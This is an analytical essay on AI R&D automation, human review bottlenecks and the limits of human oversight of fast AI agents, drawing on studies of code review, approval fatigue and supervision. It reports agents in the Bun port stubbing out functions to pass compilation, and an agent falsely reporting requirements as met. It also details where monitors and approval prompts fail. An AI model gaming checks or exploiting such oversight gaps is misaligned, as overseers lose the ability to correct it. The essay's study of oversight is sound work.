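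They also list reasons why the two steps might differ. Parallelisation penalties grow with team size, so they gave NormalCorp only 5 times SlowCorp's staff but AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's. With an exponent of 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, each is worth about a factor of three. A week may be too short to get anything started, which would exaggerate SlowCorp's handicap, so they suggest giving it two weeks. Losing the few best researchers may also hurt more than raising everyone else to their level helps.

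Another possibility is that companies already balance labour against chips, so that losing labour would slow them much more than adding labour would speed them up. Similarly, a farm would lose most of its wheat with a hundredth of its usual water but gain little with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model, without the field ever depending on a narrow balance between labour and chips.

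In the comments under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one critic objects that this history measures the wrong thing, because progress may depend on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. That number did not grow ten-million-fold, because the models grew too. More researchers with the same chips couldn't run more of these experiments. The authors reply, with low confidence, that the company could aim for a training run a thousand times smaller and do many experiments near that size. They estimate that this would lose a little over four years of progress in algorithms. The critic doubts that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, a 2019 model that was too weak to reason.

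Aschenbrenner accepts that chips would limit experiments, and expects a million times more research effort to speed up progress only about tenfold. He thinks automated researchers could cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of three to ten by avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said they already remove most bugs at small scale, before the expensive runs, which leaves less to save than Aschenbrenner suggests. They also said some algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale, which supports the critic.

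Another commenter questions the symmetry itself. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and can't complete a normal training run in a week, because today's methods developed around today's mix of people and chips. A company that had always worked under these constraints would have found better methods. Part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp gets no matching benefit from its own change. This seems to me the most damaging objection, since it challenges the comparison that is supposed to justify the tenfold figure.

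One commenter objects that a thousand research groups might produce the same 20 insights fifty times over, and expects a speed-up of 10 rather than 20. Greenblatt and Lifland had assumed that the AI researchers would think differently enough from one another to avoid this. They add that even if a is 0.4 and the extra staff multiply the labour only by five, each researcher is still 50 times faster. Together, these factors give about 240 times the labour, so a speed-up of 20 already allows for heavy losses to duplicated work and scarce chips, though no experiment has tested whether it allows for enough.

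### The port of Bun

A software project from May 2026 shows what copies can do. Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. The language Rust catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

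Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to convert it by hand. He did it in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows and a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. His estimate of a year deserves some caution because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

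Sumner first spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to expressing Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. A workflow then examined every data structure to determine when the program could safely free its memory. After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448. Two minutes later, they were interfering with one another because several agents in the same folder had run commands that set aside or erased unfinished work. He banned those commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code, with 16 agents in each.

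In each group of four agents, one wrote, two reviewed and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. One reviewer caught plausible-looking code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice. An agent that rereads its own work starts from the reasoning that led to the mistake, and reading faster does not change that.

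At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but at first none of it worked. The compiler, which translates the code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors. When told to make the code compile, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Once the program ran, the agents worked through Bun's existing tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and on 14 May every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

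The speed came from the number of copies. At 2,000 hours a year, three engineer-years are 6,000 hours of work, while 64 agents running for 11 days add up to about 16,900 hours. Each agent did about a third as much per hour as an engineer would have, although half of them were reviewing and 64 was the peak number. The work suited copies unusually well because agents could translate most files separately and the tests did not depend on the language. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* adds that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code and a large budget for tokens. Bun's rewrite cost about $165,000 at list prices.

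The port also allows a rough check of Aschenbrenner's estimate. The agents wrote 690 million tokens to replace 6,000 hours of human work. That is 115,000 tokens an hour, about 19 times the 6,000 tokens an hour he assumed. At that rate, his estimate of 100 million researchers would fall to about 5 million. Translating code probably takes more tokens per hour of human work than research does, so his estimate may need a smaller correction.

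Sumner was on the loop for most of the project. He read the guide and the memory analysis, watched the agents' output for problems, and changed the workflows when something went wrong. He checked that the reviewers were catching differences between the Zig and the Rust, and read a lot of the two versions side by side himself. Before merging the new version into the main code, he confirmed the tests were really running and tried a number of commands.

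He relied on the other agents for line-by-line review. He did not read all of the million or so lines himself, which would have meant reading 64 lines a minute, day and night, for 11 days. He did not approve each change either. The agents saved 695 changes in the busiest hour, about one every five seconds, and one night they repaired compiler errors for nearly twelve hours while the team slept.

The merge was not a finished public release, and Sumner's team then ran 11 rounds of automated security review and continuous tests with random inputs. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy.

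The team has found and fixed 19 faults that the port introduced. In one, a line of Zig both checked a condition and added a file to a list. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust removes that kind of check from the version that users receive, which also removed the step that added the file. The fault did not appear in the version that developers use for debugging.

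## How much does a human step slow the work, and what is it worth?

Once a machine does most of a job quickly, the steps left to people take up most of the time. Sumner's port of Bun would have taken far longer than 11 days if the agents had waited for him to approve each change. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the cost of such steps. If a share p of a job runs s times faster and the rest keeps its old speed, then:

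speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a machine does nine hours of a ten-hour job at 30 times human speed, and an engineer spends the remaining hour reviewing the result. The machine's part takes 18 minutes, so the whole job takes 1.3 hours, a speed-up of 7.7. An infinitely fast machine would save only those 18 minutes, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10 while the review takes an hour. If an automatic reviewer replaces the engineer and also works at 30 times human speed, the whole job takes 20 minutes.

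| Machine's speed | Time with an hour of human review | Time with automatic review | Gain from replacing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times human | 4 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 1 hour 54 minutes | 1 hour | 1.9 times |
| 30 times | 1 hour 18 minutes | 20 minutes | 3.9 times |
| 300 times | 1 hour 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 31 times |

A company gains little by dropping human review if its machine works three times as fast as a person, but at 300 times human speed, the review accounts for 97 per cent of the time spent on the job.

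### The queue for a reviewer

Applying the law to the hour of reviewing leaves out the wait before it starts, which is often longer. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the main code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, found that Claude Code's pull requests had the longest median wait for a first human review, 12.6 hours. With that wait, the job in the example would take almost 14 hours, and a faster machine could still save at most 18 minutes.

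Waits grow quickly when a reviewer is nearly fully occupied. Suppose she can clear six changes an hour. In the simplest model in queueing theory, changes arrive at random and independently of one another, the time each review takes also varies at random (with an exponential distribution), and she handles them in order. The average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is then:

1 / (6 − arrivals per hour) hours

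A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each change can clear at most six an hour. When five changes arrive an hour, each takes an hour on average to get through. At 5.8 an hour, the average rises to five hours, and at six or more the backlog grows without limit. A 16 per cent increase in the agents' output therefore makes the delay five times longer, because a reviewer who is busy 97 per cent of the time has almost no slack to clear a sudden burst. Evenly spaced arrivals would shorten the waits but would not raise the limit of six.

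A second reviewer would cut the five hours to 13 minutes, but each reviewer would be idle about half the time, and few companies like to pay for that. Agents that work through the night make the shortage of reviewers worse. A person who reviews six changes an hour for eight hours clears 48 a day, which is only enough to keep up with agents that produce two an hour around the clock.

### How one company kept up

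*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where review fell behind in this way. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

By the last month, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests each as in early 2025. AI accounts for only part of that increase. To separate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, relative to coworkers in the same month whose AI use had not changed. They mainly estimate that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been, at the level of use in April 2026. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start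 using the tools and how heavily to use them.

The company was also growing, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
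| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total tripled, these shares hide how much the counts changed. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, while the number that received a written human comment rose about 1.7 times, hardly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. So the company got very little additional close reading from each person, and kept pace by letting more pull requests skip human review.

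He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These coarse measures can miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Review also teaches developers about one another's code, and if that learning were lost, a count of undone changes would not reflect it for a long time.

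After allowing for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to the merge than others by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

People are even less involved in open software projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular projects. Agents alone reviewed 7,625 of them, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. People therefore left a recorded review on about 16 per cent of all the pull requests, though some maintainers probably read changes without commenting.

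### More code, slightly more software

If human steps limit the whole process, a large rise in code should produce a much smaller rise in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

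| Output per developer | After adopting AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The 180 per cent rise in commits and the 30 per cent rise in releases, which people usually contrast, cover different tools. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for MIT's business school, notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. Without those agents, the rise in commits is 140 per cent, still far more than the rise in releases.

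Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, much of it human. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. If code becomes unlimited while effort at the next stage stays fixed, that stage's output rises to at most:

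(1 − θ)<sup>−1/3</sup> times its old level

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when its supply of code rises by 1 per cent from the starting point. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code raises output by only 26 per cent. Even if θ is 0.9, unlimited code only slightly more than doubles output.

These limits are much lower than the tenfold limit in the ten-hour job because the model holds human effort fixed. To reach the tenfold output that Amdahl's law allows, the engineer would have to spend all nine of her freed hours reviewing other jobs. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would in practice move some of their time to the later stages. Comments at the company that He and colleagues studied suggest that this does not happen automatically.

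Human review may not be the only thing limiting releases. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps across four marketplaces has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either the additional apps are poor or customers need time to discover them. Either way, a company that dropped its reviewers would publish more apps without gaining many users.

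### The price of supervision

Human steps also cost money. Human oversight accounts for 70 to 75 per cent of the variable costs of an AI customer service agent in banking, according to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, an undated guide that quotes prices from July 2026. Tokens frequently account for only 20 to 25 per cent. On those shares, halving the oversight would cut variable costs by more than a third, compared with roughly a tenth for halving the price of tokens.

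McKinsey doesn't explain how it arrived at these shares, and they describe a type of agent rather than a measured case. It also says that writing code uses far more tokens, so the shares may be different for that work. When a bank uses agents to open accounts for new customers, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of the runs. Even with these reviewers, it estimates that the cost of opening an account can fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

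Some human steps help the work succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over six months involved at least one human intervention. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day the research staff worked, so each person had several agents to correct.

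OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the tasks and counted only those whose outcome it could establish. The figure also doesn't show how many of the successful tasks would have failed without help. A researcher might have corrected an agent's wrong approach, or only answered a question that the agent would have worked out itself an hour later. Still, the figure suggests that removing people from these tasks would reduce the waiting but also lose some of the successes.

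### What do people catch?

The broadest evidence on people and AI working together is discouraging but old. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that the combinations often fell short on decisions but showed promise on creative work.

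Combinations of people and AI did best where people outperformed the AI. Clark (2024) points out in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* that where people did worse than the AI, giving them the final say lowered the quality. His example is detecting fake reviews, which the AI alone did correctly 73 per cent of the time.

These experiments predate today's agents. A human check also mainly protects against the rare decision that does great damage, and an average over many ordinary decisions is weak evidence of how well it does so. Newer studies of code review are more useful because they show which faults people find and AI reviewers miss.

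*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on known bugs. Human reviewers had found half of them before the code was merged, and the other half were discovered later. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, included 79.6 per cent of the first half and 64.2 per cent of the second among its top five findings, or 71.9 per cent overall. Together, Claude Opus 5 and the human reviewers would have caught 82.1 per cent.

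The human share is 50 per cent because of how the researchers assembled the test, so it doesn't measure how well people review. The ten percentage points that people add are more informative, because they reflect the fifth of human-found bugs that the AI missed. The test cannot include bugs that nobody has found.

AI reviewers did far worse on the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three AI reviewers received the same changes to these files that people had reviewed, together with the full project. The best of them raised 3.9 per cent of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised and experts had confirmed. All three together raised 6.9 per cent.

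The gap between 80 per cent and 4 per cent exists because a reviewer can often demonstrate a bug by running the code, but no test can show whether a rule should exist. At the online shop, an AI reviewer could notice that new code applies each discount twice, but the shop has to decide whether a customer may combine two different discounts. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, about a quarter of the human comments concerned something missing, compared with 5 per cent of the AI comments, and the AI reviewers were much more likely to comment on formatting.

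The 4 per cent figure understates the AI reviewers' performance, because they got no credit for valid concerns that no person had raised. Such concerns seem to be common in science. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, found that 81.8 per cent of the points raised only by AI were correct.

The same study gives a reason not to replace a whole panel of human reviewers with AI. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4 per cent of the time, a human and an AI reviewer did so 5.1 per cent of the time, and two AI reviewers 20.9 per cent. Replacing one person with an AI reviewer therefore loses little variety, but each further replacement adds less that is new, because the AI reviewers tend to notice the same things.

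All these studies count the problems reviewers find. A full account would also count the good work reviewers wrongly send back and the errors they introduce when they ask for changes.

### When is the check worth an hour?

Suppose one release in fifty at the online shop has a fault that would cost $20,000, and the engineer would catch half of these faults. Her review then saves an average of $200 per release. If an automatic reviewer goes first and she catches only another 10% of all such faults, her review saves about $40, which is probably less than the shop pays her for the hour. But if the fault would cost $2 million, her review would still save an average of $4,000. So as automatic review improves, the case for human review weakens sooner for routine changes than for dangerous ones.

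A company can also keep most of the speed by having people review only some jobs. If an automatic reviewer checks everything and passes one job in ten to the engineer, the ten-hour job takes an average of 26 minutes, plus any time spent waiting for her. Ignoring any wait, that is a speed-up of 23, compared with 7.7 if she reviews everything and 30 if she reviews nothing.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, recommends that an independent agent review code and call in a person when it is uncertain or when a change crosses a set risk threshold. The paper argues that people who review large amounts of agent-written code end up approving whatever looks correct, and that waiting for their reviews will hold back every company that requires their approval.

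A threshold based on what a change touches, such as prices or customer data, is a safer trigger for human review than the agent's own uncertainty. An agent that overlooks a problem will not be uncertain about it, so AI reviewers are least likely to pass on the concerns they miss. The threshold works even if the agent notices nothing.

### A bet against Amdahl's law?

Forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that the slow human steps disappear. In the scenario *AI 2027*, later generations of AI speed up AI research by factors of 250 and then 2,000. One critic called this "a bet against Amdahl's law". Suppose that AI research consists of 200 activities, each of which makes up at least 0.1 per cent of the work. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them and no help with the other ten, those ten make up at least 1 per cent of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

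A defender of the scenario replied that its automated researchers can, by definition, do the whole job of the best human researchers at 30 times the speed. The ten hardest activities would then also run 30 times faster, raising the ceiling from 100 to 3,000. Any remaining limit would have to come from outside the researchers' own work, such as a shortage of computing power.

The critic accepted much of this but still objected about the years before such systems exist. If an AI is bad at choosing experiments, a thousand fast copies of it will also choose badly, and people will still have to choose them. Building better models may also require skills well outside the usual definition of AI research, which would take longer to automate. The defender also thought the scenario's speed-up factors were too high.

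The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it makes the forecast depend on how soon AI can do the last and hardest 1 per cent. OpenAI's figures show that in 2026 people still stepped in on ordinary tasks lasting a few hours. Amdahl's law also applies to human steps that a company keeps on purpose. If a decision used to take 1 per cent of a project's time and a person still makes it at the old pace, the project can never go more than 100 times faster, however capable the AI is. The owners may accept that limit to keep the chance to say no.

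### What stays slow without people

Removing people leaves other slow steps. Sandberg explains the law through the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. However many processors are added, the job cannot finish faster than this chain allows.

Much of the work in AI research is running experiments. If a ten-week project involved two weeks of thinking and programming and eight weeks of experiments, researchers who worked 30 times faster would finish it in just over eight weeks, a speed-up of only 1.24. More chips might shorten the experiments, but working faster does not give researchers more chips. OpenAI calls computing power a gating factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The dispute over Greenblatt and Lifland's imaginary companies was largely about how far clever researchers could get around this limit.

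Physical equipment is slower still. In the half second a robot arm needs to move, a processor running at 2 billion cycles a second goes through a billion cycles. Sandberg notes that the response time of many physical systems grows with their size, so fast controllers work best with small parts close together. A faster computer will therefore speed up a chip-sized sensor more than a crane.

Measurements also take time, because a sensor that takes readings more often collects less signal in each one. If 10,000 particles of light reach a detector every second and it takes 100 readings a second, each reading catches about 100 particles, with a random variation of about 10. At 10,000 readings a second, each catches one particle on average, and the random variation is as large as the signal. A system can always act sooner on less information, so Sandberg suggests that the real limit on the speed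 of a decision may be how much uncertainty is acceptable.

Rare faults also take time to show up, for a similar reason. If the shop's new code mishandles one order in a thousand and customers place 50 orders an hour, the fault will take an average of 20 hours to first appear. An agent can try thousands of simulated orders in that time, but they will include only the kinds of order it thought to simulate.

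These delays give people time to check the work without slowing it down. During the eight weeks of experiments, a researcher could spend days examining the plan for the next one without delaying the project. Replacing her would save her salary but wouldn't speed up the project. The discount repair leaves much less time for review. Its tests take ten minutes, so even if the engineer starts her one-hour review when the tests begin, she delays the release by fifty minutes.

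## Can a person keep watch over a system that works faster than they do?

If the engineer lets the agent carry on while she watches, she avoids the fifty-minute delay, but she can stop a mistake only after it has started. The faster the agent works, the more it does before she can react. A slower agent would solve only part of the problem, because people also miss many errors when the agent stops and waits for them.

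### What happens before the stop

A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. Her response time is the sum of these four parts, and the system keeps working throughout:

actions before the stop = actions per second × response time in seconds

Suppose an agent at the online shop is updating prices at ten a second and starts applying the wrong discount. The engineer takes two minutes to stop it, which is long enough for 1,200 wrong prices:

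| What she does | Time it takes | Wrong prices by then |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the order totals look odd | 60 seconds | 600 |
| Understands what the agent is doing | 40 seconds | 1,000 |
| Decides to stop it | 15 seconds | 1,150 |
| Finds and presses the button | 5 seconds | 1,200 |

A clerk who changed one price every ten seconds would have got only 12 wrong in that time. A better stop button could prevent at most 50 of the 1,200 wrong prices. The engineer could prevent up to 550 by stopping the agent as soon as something looked odd and working out the cause afterwards, but she would also stop it for many false alarms. All this assumes that she is watching. If she looks at the screen once every ten minutes, she will take five minutes on average just to notice the problem, and the agent will set 3,000 wrong prices in that time.

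Many agents finish before anyone could react. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, so a supervisor who needs two minutes to react would usually be too late. The longest one in a thousand stretches lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from less than 25 in late September, and then became somewhat shorter. A supervisor has plenty of time to step in during a 45-minute stretch, but only if they are still paying attention.

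The damage also depends on how many of the actions people can undo. Anthropic used Claude to classify almost a million tool calls (individual uses of software tools) by its customers' agents, and found that 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about ten of 1,200 actions would be irreversible. The rate is an average across all kinds of work, so it would be far higher for an agent that mostly emails customers.

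### How many reviewers would it take?

If the agents wait for approval instead, the difficulty is finding enough people to decide. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each takes 20 actions an hour that somebody ought to review:

1,000 agents × 20 actions = 20,000 actions an hour

20,000 actions × 30 seconds = 600,000 seconds, or about 167 hours of reviewing

The company would need 167 people reviewing without a break. To keep the agents running day and night, it would need about 700 people working 40-hour weeks, and more to prevent a queue from building up.

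If irreversible actions made up 0.8 per cent of the total and people reviewed only those, they would have 160 to review each hour. Fourteen people could review them all at five minutes per action. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of sorting in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Automatic rules would handle low-risk, reversible actions, leaving people to handle novel, irreversible or high-impact ones. The sorting has to be right, because no person checks the actions that the rules pass as routine.

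Reid and colleagues also recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the work exceeds it, the company would slow the system, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. When output tripled at the software company that He and colleagues studied, the company instead let more changes skip human review.

### Why watching is harder than doing

Mitchell and colleagues summarise a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). The more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on. Yet the company still relies on the operator for the rare cases the system can't handle. An engineer who has not touched the discount code for a year may have to repair it on the night the agent fails.

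Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is happening around them. Someone doing a job maintains it without trying, because each step depends on knowing the result of the last, but someone who only watches has to make a deliberate effort. Losing awareness lengthens the second part of the response time, since the supervisor must work out what stage the system has reached before she can judge what it is doing.

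Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, affects whether a person overseeing the system notices a problem. In a related effect called anchoring, people are more likely to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, gives examples of automation bias, including drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

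The column also describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. The column gives no sample size or details of the design, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how often this happens. Machine speed is an unlikely explanation, because people brake for obstacles every day at ordinary road speeds when they, rather than the car, are doing the driving.

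### The button that people always press

Approval prompts can help a person keep watch by pausing the system until they have considered an action. However, Anthropic found that Claude Code's prompts led to approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention. Anthropic says users now approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier figure of 93 per cent.

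A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 commands in a hundred if 97 were harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which shows that they do object to some proposals. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command, because a user can reject a safe plan when she wanted something else.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

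People stopped only six commands that the automatic check would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. In the code review test described earlier, by contrast, people added ten percentage points to what the best AI reviewer caught. Code reviewers have to understand the program, whereas someone answering a permission prompt sees one command out of dozens in the middle of other work.

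Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in an environment that Anthropic had set up for the study, where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of their own, so developers may be more careful with real projects. Willison accepts that people won't stay safe by clicking "OK" every few steps, but points out that the automatic check let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems that customers use.

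The agent waits at each permission prompt, so its speed did not limit how long the testers had to read. A fast agent produces more prompts, and the fall from 17 to 5 per cent in the share of dangerous commands stopped suggests that the number of prompts matters. But even fresh testers let about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands through, so most would still have been approved if there had been fewer prompts.

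By June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, often one broad enough to allow nearly any command.

### From approving to watching

Anthropic found that people approve fewer steps as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches in which Claude works before stopping), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

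Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. That is plausible, but the figures are not enough to establish it. A turn without approvals probably contains more steps, so a person could interrupt more turns while checking a smaller share of what the agent does. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

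The reasons for interrupting are also mostly mundane. In 32 per cent of cases, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent, Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In another 7 per cent, people already had enough help to continue alone. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but not that they would have spotted a dangerous action.

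People oversee AI agents less on harder tasks. Among Anthropic's customers who build their own agents, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude partly compensates by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But it can ask only about uncertainties it recognises, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments.

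People who no longer approve each step can also run several agents at once. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually keeps three or four sessions going and will "just check in when I need to". With four sessions, each gets at most a quarter of his attention on average. He goes back to approving actions himself when the work affects other teams.

### What experienced developers do

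Click logs cannot show how carefully someone reads. To study that, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, speaking to each for about an hour in July and August 2025. All of the developers used agents at work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

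The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted a plan with it and divided the job into small parts. One said he had learned "as a hard lesson" not to be completely hands-off, because an agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the project.

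The developers rarely watched the agent work, partly because the tasks were small and they could soon examine the finished result. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning, and when they noticed trouble, it was often from an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run. Stepping in also achieved little. One developer found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

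The developers therefore did most of their checking at the end, using four shortcuts. They assumed the agent had done what its plan said, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and said "they looked legit".

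Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. But the study of scientific reviewing found that AI systems tend to notice the same things, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

A few developers still checked the agents' code closely. One read and approved every line of serious work, because his colleagues made decisions in meetings that depended on him knowing exactly what the code did. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would rely on.

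Faster agents make checking harder because they produce more code, and after every correction someone has to read the code again in case the agent has changed something else. But code written by an agent is also unfamiliar to the developer, however fast or slow the agent is. One developer who wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, spent quite a while working out the code because the agent had written it.

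Seventeen interviews, most of them at one company, can't show how common these habits are. The developers also had generous budgets and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents now run for longer, so watching them while they work may matter more than it did in 2025.

### Checking a job that has finished

If speed were the main obstacle to oversight, people should do well once the agent has stopped. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

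In the first study, participants supervised three live tasks at once. In one, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. One participant noticed this only because they happened to be looking at the screen at the right moment.

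The second study compared three ways of summarising finished runs. A flowchart of the agent's steps worked worst, with participants recognising wrong answers as wrong only 39 per cent of the time. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they did so 65 per cent of the time, though each design was tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes that mistake easy because it can show that the agent visited the right page without showing that it misread the price there.

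For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list into a new interface with ticks for completed requirements and links to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The counts in this table follow from the published averages:

| | Original log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
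| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new interface, participants caught errors sooner but caught no more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that they would otherwise have rejected. They also became more confident in their mistakes. The interface's green ticks may have contributed to this, because a tick appeared when the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even if the report was wrong.

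With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, participants accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, even though they had a finished run to review, a browser to check it with and several minutes to spend. If 1,000 agents each completed one such job an hour, checking the results at this pace would take about 65 people, and they would still miss many errors.

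### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

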